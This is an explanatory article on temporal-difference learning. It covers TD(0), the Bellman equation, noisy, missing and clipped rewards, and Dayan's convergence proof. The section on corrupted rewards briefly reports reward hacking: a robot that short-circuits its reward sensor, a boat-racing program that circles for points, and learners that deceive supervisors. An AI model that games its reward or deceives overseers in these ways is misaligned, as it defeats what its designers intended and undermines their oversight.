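# Temporal-difference learning from noisy and misleading rewards

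## What does temporal-difference learning estimate, and from what?

Temporal-difference (TD) learning predicts how much reward a process will bring in the long run by correcting each prediction towards the one made a step later. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards instead of worked examples. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program already adjusted its evaluation of a board position towards its evaluation of the position that followed. Almost thirty years later, Sutton (1988) developed the formal theory in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, studying the method separately from the larger programs that had contained it.

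### States, rewards and value

The learner watches a process that moves through a finite set of states, one step at a time. A state describes the current situation, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the position of a self-driving vehicle and the health of a patient as examples. From state s, the process moves to state s′ with a fixed transition probability P(s, s′). This probability does not depend on how the process reached s, which is the Markov property. Each state also has a numerical reward r(s).

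In most of reinforcement learning the program also chooses actions, but basic TD learning only estimates how much reward a fixed rule for acting, called a policy, earns. Estimating this reward is called prediction, which, as Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not mean forecasting the next observation. Once the policy is fixed, the problem can be described without actions, as a Markov reward process, which consists of states, transition probabilities and rewards. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same process as a decision process with only one action available.

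Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps ahead enters the sum with weight γ to the power t. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

With γ = 0.9, a reward loses half its weight after six to seven steps. Chen and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, here 10 steps, because it gives the time scale over which future rewards still matter. The effective horizon also limits the values, so if no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 10.

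Computing an infinite sum over all possible futures looks hopeless, but the sum has a structure that makes it easy. The value of a state equals the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′), or for all states at once, V = r + γPV.

This is the Bellman equation, a system of linear equations, one per state, with exactly one solution. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of uniqueness in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. In outline, if two solutions differed by a vector x, then x would equal γPx. Every entry of Px is a weighted average of the entries of x, so none is larger in size than the largest entry of x. Multiplying by γ shrinks them further, so x can equal γPx only if x = 0.

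A process with two states, A and B, is enough to show all of this. Wherever the process is, a fair coin decides whether the next state is A or B. The reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, and γ = 0.9. Write m for the average of the two values. The Bellman equation then reads

V(A) = 1 + 0.9m and V(B) = 0 + 0.9m.

Averaging the two lines gives m = 0.5 + 0.9m, so m = 5. Hence V(A) = 5.5 and V(B) = 4.5.

Adding up the discounted rewards directly gives the same answer. *Linking PageRank, Time Reversal, and Policy Evaluation* (2026) writes the solution as the sum r + γPr + γ²P²r + …, whose terms are the discounted expected rewards at each step. Starting from A, the first reward is 1 and each later reward averages 0.5. After discounting, the later rewards contribute 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5, for a total of 5.5. The values of the two states differ by exactly 1 because a coin flip chooses each next state,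 so the starting state affects only the first reward.

Anyone who knows P and r can also approach the solution by putting any guess into the right-hand side of the equation, then repeating with each result. Starting from (0, 0) for A and B, this gives (1, 0), then (1.45, 0.45), then (1.855, 0.855). Both estimates are 4.5 too low after the first round, 4.05 after the second, and 3.645 after the third. Belomestny and colleagues show that in any Markov reward process, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

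### The TD(0) update

A TD learner knows neither the transition probabilities nor the reward function. It only watches the process run. In the tabular case it keeps one separate estimate for each state, with nothing shared between states. Write V̂(s) for the current estimate, to keep it apart from the true value V(s). Each time the process leaves a state s, the learner has three pieces of information: the state, the reward R that came with it, and the next state s′. From these it computes the TD error,

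δ = R + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s),

and moves the estimate for s by a fraction α of it, the step size:

V̂(s) ← V̂(s) + αδ.

This rule, called TD(0), leaves the estimates for all other states unchanged. The TD error is the difference between the old estimate for s and a revised one, which uses the reward just received and the state just reached.

In this example, the two-state process runs A, B, A, A. Both estimates start at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the learner receives the correct reward every time.

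| Step | Move | Reward | TD error | Changed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 | A: 0.1 |
| 2 | B to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.09 | B: 0.009 |
| 3 | A to A | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.99 | A: 0.199 |

In the second step, the estimate for B rises even though B gives no reward. The rise comes entirely from the estimate for A, which was only one step old and far too low, but still moved B's estimate in the right direction. After three steps, the estimates are still far from 5.5 and 4.5, as expected with such a small step size.

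Individual TD errors can be nonzero even when the estimates are correct. With the true values, a step from A gives a TD error of 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 − 5.5 = 0.45 if the coin sends the process back to A, and 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 − 5.5 = −0.45 if it sends the process to B. Steps from B give the same two errors. The average TD error in a state equals the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation for that state, so only the true values make the average zero in every state. TD(0) therefore solves the Bellman equation from samples. Chen and colleagues place it within stochastic approximation, a technique that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced in 1951 for solving equations when every evaluation has random error.

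TD(0) also needs little memory. For a process with 1,000 states, it stores 1,000 value estimates, while a learner that first estimated the transition probabilities would store a million probabilities, one for every pair of states.

### Why correct one guess by another?

The obvious alternative to temporal-difference learning is to wait until the process has run, add up the discounted rewards that followed, and correct the estimate towards that total. It seems odd to prefer an unfinished estimate to the real outcome.

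Sutton gives two reasons for learning from later predictions instead of waiting for the outcome. The first is that learning can happen sooner. Suppose a weather forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday, and the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. On Tuesday, a TD method can already raise its predictions for days like Monday, while the conventional method has to store the week's forecasts until Saturday and then correct them all together. The second reason is that in some problems the full outcome never arrives. Sutton's example is the total return on a company's shares, which nobody knows in full unless the company goes out of business. The two-state process also never ends, so its full outcome never arrives, although discounting makes the distant part negligible.

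The other reason is accuracy. Suppose a position in a board game has led to a loss in 90% of many past games. A player reaches a position never seen before, moves from there into the bad one, and wins by luck. A method that learns from outcomes treats the new position as a winning one. A TD method rates it about as low as the bad position, which is more accurate because the luck came later and had nothing to do with the new position. The estimate for the bad position is also based on many games instead of one.

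The argument depends on the bad position being equally bad however the player got there. Sutton notes that the TD method could do worse if the bad position always led to a win when it followed the new one. The position on the board would then not be a complete state, and the Markov property would fail. The argument also depends on the existing estimate being roughly right, which it is not early in learning.

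Sutton tested the idea on a random walk. A marker starts in the middle of a row of seven places and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end, and the learner has to predict the probability of finishing on the right. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and showed each set to the learner repeatedly until its estimates stopped changing. Correcting only towards the next prediction, a rule called TD(0), gave the smallest average error. Correcting towards the final outcome did worse, even though it fits the outcomes in the training set as closely as possible, because it also fits the chance variation in those ten walks. Sutton proved that TD(0), trained in this way, converges to the predictions that would be correct if the transition frequencies in the training set were the real probabilities.

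TD(λ) is a range of methods between these two. They correct estimates towards a weighted mix of targets, in which the target that uses k observed rewards and then an estimate of the rest has weight (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹. Setting λ = 0 gives TD(0), and setting λ = 1 makes the full outcome the target. When Sutton showed each training set only once, a λ near 0.3 did best.

Sutton calls learning from one's own earlier estimates "bootstrapping", and says it may be why TD methods are both efficient and hard to analyse or have confidence in.

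### True reward and observed reward

In the worked example, the learner always received the correct reward. Much of the theory assumes at least this. Chen and colleagues, for instance, assume for simplicity that the learner knows the reward function from the start, and add that the assumption can often be relaxed. When the reward function is known, the only randomness in the TD error comes from the next state.

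In practice, whatever produces the reward number can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) therefore distinguishes the true reward from the observed reward. The true reward is the quantity the designers care about, r(s) in the notation above. The observed reward is the number that reaches the learner, R in the update. In this terminology, value always means the discounted sum of true rewards.

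In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward regardless of the true reward. A smaller fault, such as a dirt sensor that reads a little high on one visit and a little low on the next, also makes the observed reward differ from the true reward.

A person who gives the rewards can also err, and Everitt and colleagues mention supervisors whom the learner deceives or improperly influences. Suppose someone scores the robot's cleaning from the doorway. The score is generous on some days and harsh on others, depending on the person's mood. But the person can never see dirt under the rug from there, so a room with hidden dirt always gets too high a score.

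A reward can mislead even when nothing is broken. Everitt and colleagues also describe a boat-racing game in which a program earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The score counter worked as built, but it counted something other than what the designers wanted.

In all these cases the learner sees only the observed reward. If the sensor reports 3 instead of 1 at the third step of the worked example, where the process leaves A and returns to A, the TD error becomes 3 + 0.09 − 0.1 = 2.99, and the estimate for A rises to 0.399 instead of 0.199. Bootstrapping spreads this error to other states by the same route as it spreads information. A move from B to A would now produce a TD error of 0.35 instead of 0.17, so the estimate for B would rise too fast even with a perfect sensor in B.

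This one report is not enough to identify the kind of sensor that sent it. The sensor might read 3 on half of the visits to A and −1 on the other half, which averages to the correct 1, or it might be stuck at 3. The update is the same in both cases, and the difference only builds up over many visits. The condition that will matter is conditional unbiasedness, which means that the observed reward in each state equals the true reward on average, given everything that happened before.

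Each correction a TD learner makes therefore combines a reported reward that may be wrong with an estimate that is still being learned. Do the estimates converge, and if so, do they converge to the true values, 5.5 and 4.5?

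## When is noisy feedback unbiased in the sense that matters?

TD(0) can tolerate very large errors in the reward reports, even if the sensor never gives the correct number, as long as the reports are conditionally unbiased.

### The condition

Write sₜ for the state at step t and Rₜ for the report that comes with it. The history at step t contains all earlier states and reports and the current state, but not Rₜ or the next state. Reports are conditionally unbiased if, at every step,

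E[ Rₜ | history up to and including sₜ ] = r(sₜ),

where the vertical bar means "given". A sensor in A that reports 10 on a random tenth of the visits and 0 on the rest meets this condition, although it reads too low nine times out of ten.

*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) describes uncorrupted rewards in nearly the same way, with each state having a reward distribution with a fixed mean and bounded variance. The reward itself varies, instead of a sensor measuring a fixed reward with error. The update is the same in both cases, so r(s) can also stand for the mean of a varying reward.

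Under this condition, the TD error in state s splits into a part that the learner would compute if it knew r and P, and a noise term wₜ:

δₜ = [ r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) V̂(s′) − V̂(s) ] + wₜ,

wₜ = [ Rₜ − r(s) ] + γ [ V̂(sₜ₊₁) − Σ P(s, s′) V̂(s′) ].

The noise consists of the error in the reported reward and the random variation from the next state. Given the history, the first averages zero because of conditional unbiasedness, and the second because of the Markov property. The noise is therefore a martingale difference, a term with mean zero given everything before it. A running total of such terms behaves like the winnings of a gambler who plays only fair games. The next round is fair even if the gambler raises the stake after a loss or switches to another game.

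This is why the noise terms need not be independent. A later term w₂ averages zero whatever value an earlier term w₁ had, so the product w₁w₂ also averages zero. The same holds for every pair of terms, so the variance of the sum is just the sum of the variances. If no term has a variance above σ², the average of n terms has a variance of at most σ²/n, as with independent noise. The variances can differ, and the noise does not need a bell-shaped distribution, because the calculation uses only the mean and variance of each term.

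An average of n terms is the easiest case because the target stays fixed. In TD(0) the target moves with the estimates, so it is harder to prove that the effect of the noise still vanishes, but the proof starts from the same condition. In *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, Tsitsiklis (1994) assumes that, given the history, the noise has mean zero and a variance below a bound that may grow with the square of the estimates. His main application is Q-learning, a relative of TD learning that also learns which actions to choose. For TD(λ), Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, proved convergence with probability one in processes that eventually end, for any reward distributions with finite variance.

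The standard proofs assume that the noise has finite variance, which rules out noise dominated by rare, enormous errors. Chandak, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation*, dropped this assumption for a broad class of stochastic approximation methods. They assumed independent noise with mean zero, for which the average of |noise|ᵖ is finite only up to some power p between 1 and 2. The estimates still converge, but more slowly. With finite variance, the typical error after k steps shrinks like k^(−1/2), so cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many steps. With p = 1.5, the guarantee weakens to k^(−1/3), which means 1,000 times as many. In one of their simulations, the noise was so heavy-tailed that it had no mean, and the estimates did not appear to converge.

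### Why a zero average over all visits is not enough

It is tempting to call a sensor unbiased if its errors cancel over the whole run. Suppose that the sensor in the two-state process reads 0.6 too low in A and 0.6 too high in B. The process spends half its time in each state, so the errors cancel exactly. The learner now receives 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B. The average report is still 0.5 and the average value m is still 5, but the limits are

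V(A) = 0.4 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.9 and V(B) = 0.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1.

The true values are 5.5 and 4.5, so the learner ranks the worse state above the better one. Any error above 0.5 in this pattern reverses the order.

The cancellation does not help because reports from B never enter the reward part of the update for A. Each estimate averages the reports from its own state, and all the reports in A are too low. Adding random noise to the 0.4 and 0.6 would slow learning but not change these limits.

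### Noise that depends on the state or on the next state

Noise can be much larger in one state than in another without changing the limits of the value estimates. If the rewards reported from A vary by 5 in either direction and those from B by 0.1, both still average to the true reward, so the limits stay at 5.5 and 4.5. The estimate for A takes longer to settle, and until it does, its errors also affect the estimate for B through bootstrapping.

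A report can also depend on the next state without changing the average TD error. Suppose the sensor in A reads 2 whenever the process returns to A and 0 whenever it moves to B. The TD error adds this report to the discounted estimate of the next state, so both terms depend on where the process goes. The average of their sum still equals the sum of their averages. The reports from A average 1 over both moves, so the average TD error is the same as with a perfect sensor.

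Dependence between the reward and the next state changes only the variance of the TD error. At the true values, the random next state contributes 0.45 or −0.45 to the TD error in A, and this sensor adds 1 or −1 with the same sign, so the variance is 1.45², or about 2.1. It would be about 1.2 if the two parts were independent, and only 0.3 if the sensor read 0 before a return to A and 2 before a move to B. Tsitsiklis notes in a bracketed remark that this dependence at most doubles his bound on the variance, and that the theorem still holds.

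Tsitsiklis does, however, require the learner to set the step size before it sees the noise. Tabular TD(0) normally does this, since the current state and the past determine which estimate changes and by what fraction of the TD error. A learner that skipped every update after a move to B would keep only the reports of 2 from A, so the correlation would bias its estimate for A.

### A rater whose mood persists

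The mood of a human rater, like the one in the doorway, can last for many steps. In the two-state process, suppose a rater adds 0.6 to each report when in a good mood and subtracts 0.6 when in a bad one, and the mood flips with probability 0.05 at each step. The errors average zero in both A and B over the long run, but not when conditioned on the history. After a generous report, the next error is 0.6 with probability 0.95 and −0.6 with probability 0.05, which averages 0.54. The reports are therefore not conditionally unbiased, and the noise is not a martingale difference.

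With suitably shrinking step sizes, the estimates converge to the true values all the same. The reason is easiest to see from the errors alone. Write eₜ for the rater's error at step t. Given the past, the next error averages 0.9eₜ. Now rewrite the error as

eₜ = (10eₜ₊₁ − 9eₜ) + 10(eₜ − eₜ₊₁).

The first bracket has mean zero given the past, so it is a martingale difference. When the second part is summed over many steps, everything cancels except the first and last terms, and the total never exceeds 12. The mood therefore acts like zero-mean noise plus a remainder that becomes negligible in any long average. *A Diffusion Approximation for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Features under Markovian Noise* (2026) uses the same kind of split for correlated noise in TD(0).

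Because this mood persists, averaging it out takes about 19 times as many steps as averaging out a mood that changes at random every time. The first bracket has a variance of 6.84, while a single error has a variance of 0.36.

*The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2024) proves a general result for noise generated by a Markov chain, which covers this rater if the chain includes both the state and the mood. The estimates follow the update averaged over the chain's long-run distribution. In the example, that average contains the mean report in A, which is 1, and the mean report in B, which is 0. Conditional unbiasedness is therefore sufficient for correct limits but not necessary. The mean report in each state has to be right in the long run, and the mood has to be unrelated to the state. If the rater's mood improves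 in A and worsens in B, the reports from A are too high on average and the limits change.

Chandak and colleagues also analysed noise that stays correlated for much longer, where the correlation between steps h apart falls only like h^(−δ), with δ between 0 and 1. They found that the mean squared error after k steps falls at the same slow rate, k^(−δ). With δ = 0.5, cutting the root mean squared error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps.

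If a rater's mood stays the same throughout a run, it biases that run's estimates, even if the effect averages out across runs. Suppose a coin flip before each run decides whether the rater will be generous or harsh throughout. A generous rater leads to estimates of 11.5 and 10.5, and a harsh one to −0.5 and −1.5. Over many runs the estimates average exactly 5.5 and 4.5, but in each run both estimates end 6 away from those averages.

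A bias that disappears over time does no lasting harm. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2024) splits the noise into a martingale difference and a biased part, and proves that a class of algorithms converges provided the biased part shrinks to zero relative to the size of the estimates. In the paper's application, the bias comes from quantities that the algorithm is still estimating. A sensor that gradually calibrates itself would be a similar case.

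### Missing and clipped reports

So far a report has arrived at every step, but often some are missing. If the chance of a report going missing doesn't depend on its content, the learner can skip those updates and will only learn more slowly. If low rewards are more likely to go missing, skipping the updates biases what it learns. Suppose the reward in A is 3 on half the visits and −1 on the other half, so that it averages 1 as before, but half of the −1s never arrive. Two thirds of the reports that arrive from A are then 3s, and their mean is 1.67. All reports from B arrive and are correct.

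| What the learner does | Mean report used in A | Limit for A | Limit for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives every report | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Skips the update when a report is missing | 1.67 | 9.17 | 7.5 |
| Counts a missing report as 0 | 1.25 | 6.88 | 5.63 |

In the second row, the learner receives only true rewards, but its estimates are still far too high. Because of bootstrapping, the estimate for B also ends up 3 too high.

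Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, give examples from health care and marketing. Patients whose symptoms are getting worse are more likely to skip a symptom questionnaire. In online advertising, good outcomes can be the ones that go missing, because a customer who clicks an advertisement on a phone and makes a large purchase on a computer may never be linked to the click, while the absence of a purchase is easy to record. Wei and colleagues point out that the mean of the observed rewards then generally differs from the true mean even within a single state and action, so conditional unbiasedness fails.

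Ratings by people have the same problem. Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied a large set of eBay transactions at a time when more than 99% of the feedback on the site was positive. They found that traders were more likely to leave feedback when satisfied, so the published ratings understated the risk of a bad trade. A learner that used those ratings as rewards would overvalue trading, and more ratings of the same kind would not correct the error.

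Clipping replaces any report outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. If the learner clips A's reports of 3 and −1 to the range from −1 to 1, they become 1 and −1, which average 0. The limits for A and B are then both 0. Clipping is harmless if all reports fall inside the range, or if it cuts equally on both sides of the true reward.

Designers often clip rewards on purpose. To let one program, DQN, learn to play many Atari video games with the same settings, its designers clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues describe in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016). In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but DQN counted it as 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that the program then maximises how often it scores instead of how much, which sometimes leads to quite different play. *Return-based Scaling*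 (2021) names Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping can make impossible to solve, but also reports good results from clipping overall, because many Atari games reward frequent scoring anyway. The Atari experiments in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clip rewards during training but report the full game scores.

Clipping is justified when the noise has infinite variance, because a single huge reported reward can ruin an estimate. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2023) proves that TD learning can handle such rewards if it clips its updates dynamically. A tighter limit makes the updates steadier but more biased. A fixed limit can leave a permanent bias, but raising the limit over time can let the bias fade.

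### Correct rewards credited to the wrong state

A perfect reward sensor is not enough if the learner is unsure which state it is in. Larsen, Leslie and colleagues studied this problem in *Posterior Weighted Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (*Neural Computation*, 2010) because animals and people often have to learn from ambiguous stimuli. In their model, each state i has a mean reward μ(i). On each trial the learner names one state as the most likely and is right with a known probability ρ. The learner estimates only these mean rewards, without considering future states, which corresponds to TD(0) with γ = 0.

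The simplest method credits the whole reward to the most likely state. One might hope that the mistakes would average out, but with two equally common states the estimate for state 1 settles around

ρμ(1) + (1 − ρ)μ(2).

A fraction 1 − ρ of the rewards credited to state 1 come from state 2, and more data does not change that fraction. In the simulations, the true means were 6 and 2. At ρ = 0.8 the formula gives 5.2 and 2.8, and at ρ = 0.5 it gives 4 for both. The simulated estimates matched the formula closely.

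For learning, the rewards need to be unbiased given the state whose estimate the learner changes, but they are unbiased only given the true state. The same problem arises in the two-state process if the learner mistakes A for B, or B for A, on a random fifth of the steps. The rewards credited to A then average 0.8 and those credited to B average 0.2, so the limits of the value estimates are 5.3 for A and 4.7 for B.

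Larsen and colleagues then tried dividing each update between the states in proportion to the learner's confidence, which made the estimates worse. At ρ = 0.8, the estimates converge to 4.72 and 3.28, because the rewards from the two states now mix twice, once when the learner misjudges the state and again when it divides the update.

Their third method uses the reward as evidence of which state the learner was in. If the current estimates are near 6 and 2, a reward of 5.8 almost certainly came from the first state, whatever the stimulus looked like. The learner calculates the probability of each state after seeing the reward and weights its updates by those probabilities. With this rule, the average update is zero when the estimates equal the true means, and the simulated estimates were correct at most levels of confidence. At low confidence, the learner sometimes assigned the two means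 to the wrong states after early mistakes that later rewards seemed to confirm. Unlike ordinary TD(0), the method also needs a model of how rewards are distributed in each state.

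## What did Dayan prove in 1992?

Before 1988, nobody had proved that any TD method converges to the correct predictions. Witten had sketched a proof in 1977 for a method that predicts discounted costs, but according to Sutton the sketch left out many steps and the theorem appears to be false. In 1988, Sutton proved that the estimates of TD(0) become correct on average. Engineers already had a proof of this for the Widrow–Hoff rule of 1960, which corrects predictions towards the final outcome and makes the same total change after each sequence as TD(1). For λ between 0 and 1, Sutton only conjectured the result.

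Peter Dayan proved the conjecture in *The Convergence of TD(λ) for General λ* (1992). The same paper shows that a version of TD(0) converges with probability one, a much stronger guarantee that covers fewer methods.

### A process that ends

Dayan used Sutton's setting, in which the process is certain to end eventually. When it ends, the learner receives a random payoff z. There are no other rewards and no discounting, so the value of a state is the mean payoff of a process that starts there.

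In Sutton's random walk, the reward is 1 if the marker finishes on the right and 0 if it finishes on the left. The five inner places are numbered 1 to 5 from the left, and the marker starts at 3. The value of each place is the average of the values on either side, so the values rise in equal steps from 1/6 at place 1 to 5/6 at place 5.

For the general formula, let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities between states where the process continues. Let h(i) be the probability that the process ends on the next step from state i, multiplied by the mean payoff if it does. In the random walk, h is 1/2 for place 5 and 0 for the others. The values then satisfy

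V = h + QV, so V = (I − Q)⁻¹h,

where I is the identity matrix. This is the Bellman equation again, with h in place of r and Q in place of γP. The restriction to a final payoff matters less than it seems. A discount factor of 0.9 gives the same values as a process that stops with probability 0.1 after each step, and Sutton notes that the 1988 theorems carry over, with small changes, to rewards received along the way.

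The learner waits for the end of a walk before it changes any estimate. Suppose all five estimates are 0.5 and the marker goes from 3 to 4 to 5 and off the right end. TD(λ) then corrects the estimates towards these targets:

| Place | Target, λ = 0 | Target, λ = 0.5 | Target, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a step size of 0.1, TD(0) raises only the estimate for place 5, to 0.55, while TD(1) raises all three estimates to 0.55. If a walk visits a place several times, the learner adds up the changes from all the visits.

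Waiting until the end makes the proof easier because the estimates stay fixed while the learner computes the changes. But Sutton points out that all previously studied TD methods had updated their estimates immediately, so the theorems do not strictly apply to them.

### Theorem T

Dayan's main result is called Theorem T in Dayan and Sejnowski (1994), *TD(λ) Converges with Probability 1*. It applies to any process that has a finite number of states, is certain to end, can reach every state from its starting states, and has payoffs with finite means, provided the vectors describing the states are linearly independent. For any λ from 0 to 1, there is an ε > 0 such that, with any fixed step size between 0 and ε and any initial estimates, the expected estimates converge to (I − Q)⁻¹h.

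The proof requires every state to be reachable because the learner never corrects its estimate for a state it never visits. The vectors matter when the learner does not use a table but calculates its estimate for a state by multiplying each entry of that state's vector by an adjustable weight and adding the results. A table is the special case in which each vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the vectors are linearly independent, the weights can be set to produce any combination of estimates, including the correct one, although correcting the estimate for one state can also change the estimates for others. Dayan also analysed linearly dependent vectors, with which the correct combination may be impossible to produce.

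The largest safe step size depends on the process, and the learner cannot find it from the theorem without knowing Q. For tabular TD(0) on the random walk, it is about 0.46. With a step size of 0.1 and initial estimates of 0.5, the expected estimates change as follows.

| Walks | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
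| 1 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.330 | 0.448 | 0.500 | 0.552 | 0.670 |
| 50 | 0.178 | 0.342 | 0.500 | 0.658 | 0.822 |
| Limit | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.833 |

Noise in the payoffs would not change this table if the mean payoffs stayed the same. Theorem T holds even when the payoffs have infinite variance, unlike most results on noise in the previous section.

Dayan's paper defines the correct prediction as the mean of the payoffs the learner receives, and it does not discuss payoffs that are wrong on average. If a faulty counter paid 0.2 at the left end of the walk instead of 0, the theorem would still hold, but the expected estimates would converge to the correct values for a walk whose left end really pays 0.2.

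### Looking r steps ahead

Dayan extended the result from λ = 0 to general λ using an analysis from Christopher Watkins's 1989 doctoral thesis. The analysis concerns the r-step estimate for a state, which is the learner's current estimate for the state the process reaches r steps later, or the payoff if the process has already ended. In the walk from 3 to 4 to 5 and off the right end, the one-step estimate for place 3 is the current estimate for place 4, and the two-step estimate is the current estimate for place 5. For three or more steps, the estimate is the payoff, 1.

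When r-step estimates are averaged over all possible walks, their largest error is no larger than the largest error in the current estimates. Let x be the list of errors in the current estimates, one per state. If a walk has ended within r steps, its payoff is correct on average and adds no error. If it is still running, it adds the error in the current estimate for the state it has reached. The average errors of the r-step estimates are therefore Qʳx. Each row of Qʳ lists the probabilities of being in each state after r steps, which add up to the probability that the walk is still running. This sum is at most 1, so no entry of Qʳx is larger in absolute value than the largest absolute value in x.

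If all five estimates are 0.2 too high, the one-step and two-step estimates from place 3 are also 0.2 too high, because a walk from the middle takes at least three steps to end. A quarter of the walks end at the third step, so the three-step estimate is only 0.15 too high on average. Jaakkola and colleagues note that without discounting, an r-step estimate is strictly better only once r passes a threshold that depends on the chain. With discounting, it is strictly better from the first step.

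"Better" here means that the largest error among all the states gets smaller. A single estimate can still get worse. For example, if the estimate for place 3 is right and the one for place 4 is too high, the correction after a move from 3 to 4 makes the estimate for place 3 wrong.

TD(λ) mixes these estimates with its usual weights, (1 − λ)λʳ⁻¹, so the average error of the combined target is Mx, where

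M = (1 − λ)(Q + λQ² + λ²Q³ + …) = (1 − λ)Q(I − λQ)⁻¹.

When λ = 0, M equals Q. As λ approaches 1, M approaches zero, because the target becomes the actual payoff, which is correct on average no matter how bad the current estimates are.

### The matrix that multiplies the error

The next step is to work out how much one complete walk changes the expected error. Let d(i) be the average number of visits to state i in one walk. In Sutton's random walk, the averages for places 1 to 5 are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. On each visit, the learner moves the estimate by a fraction α of the distance to the target. With a table, one walk therefore turns the expected errors x into

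(I − αD(I − M))x,

where D is the matrix with the numbers d(i) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each new walk is independent of the earlier ones, so the same matrix applies every time. After n walks, the initial errors have been multiplied by its nth power, and the theorem holds if these powers shrink to zero.

The update is linear in both the payoff and the estimates, so the random payoffs affect the expected result only through their mean. This is why a finite mean is enough.

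With a table and a small step size, the reason the powers go to zero is fairly simple. Each new error is a weighted average of an old error and the average error of a target, so the largest error cannot grow, and every walk that reaches the end brings in a payoff with no error. This argument fails with other vectors, because correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Sutton and Dayan needed an argument that covers both cases.

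It starts with TD(0). Let μ(i) be the probability that a walk starts in state i, p(i, j) the probability of a move from i to j, and e(i) the probability that the process ends on the next step from i. For any list of errors x, some algebra gives

2xᵀD(I − Q)x = Σ d(i)p(i, j)(x(i) − x(j))² + Σ d(i)e(i)x(i)² + Σ μ(i)x(i)².

None of the terms on the right can be negative. For the total to be zero, the errors would have to be equal in any two states linked by a possible move, and zero in every state from which the process can end directly. Since the process can always find its way to an end, all the errors would then have to be zero. The left-hand side is therefore positive for any nonzero x, which means that the matrix D(I − Q) is positive definite. (Sutton's proof reaches the same conclusion by comparing the diagonal entries of a related matrix with the others.)

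If all the estimates in the random walk are 0.2 too high, the first sum is zero because neighbouring errors are equal. The second sum is 0.04 and comes from places 1 and 5, which are next to the ends. The third sum is also 0.04 and comes from the starting place.

The same argument works if each move is replaced by a jump of r steps and μ(i) by the average number of visits to i during the first r steps, so D(I − Qʳ) is positive definite for every r. For λ below 1, D(I − M) is a weighted average of these matrices with positive weights, so it is positive definite too. For λ = 1, the matrix is D, which is positive definite because it is a diagonal matrix with only positive numbers on its diagonal.

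For general vectors, let X be the matrix whose columns are the state vectors. The expected errors in the estimates are then multiplied by I − αXᵀXD(I − M) after each walk. Linear independence makes XᵀX positive definite, and the product of XᵀX and D(I − M) then has only eigenvalues with positive real parts. An eigenvalue κ of the product corresponds to a factor of 1 − ακ in each walk. If κ = a + bi with a > 0, the size of this factor is below 1 as long as

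α < 2a/(a² + b²).

The ε in the theorem is the smallest of these limits over all the eigenvalues. With any smaller step size, every part of the expected error shrinks by a constant factor per walk, which completes the proof.

For the random walk with a table, the eigenvalues can be calculated directly. The middle columns below show the part of the error that shrinks most slowly when the step size is 0.1. For λ below 1, this part makes the estimates all too high or all too low.

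| λ | Factor per walk | Walks needed to halve it | Largest safe step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.975 | about 28 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.958 | about 16 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.900 | about 7 | 0.67 |

TD(1) clearly does best in this table, but it gave the worst estimates in Sutton's experiments on the same walk. The results differ because the table shows the expected error, which leaves out the variance.

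### What happens in a single run

After the first walk in the earlier example, the expected estimate for place 5 is 0.525. No run has this estimate. In half of the runs the marker leaves on the right and the estimate becomes 0.55, and in the other half the estimate stays at 0.5.

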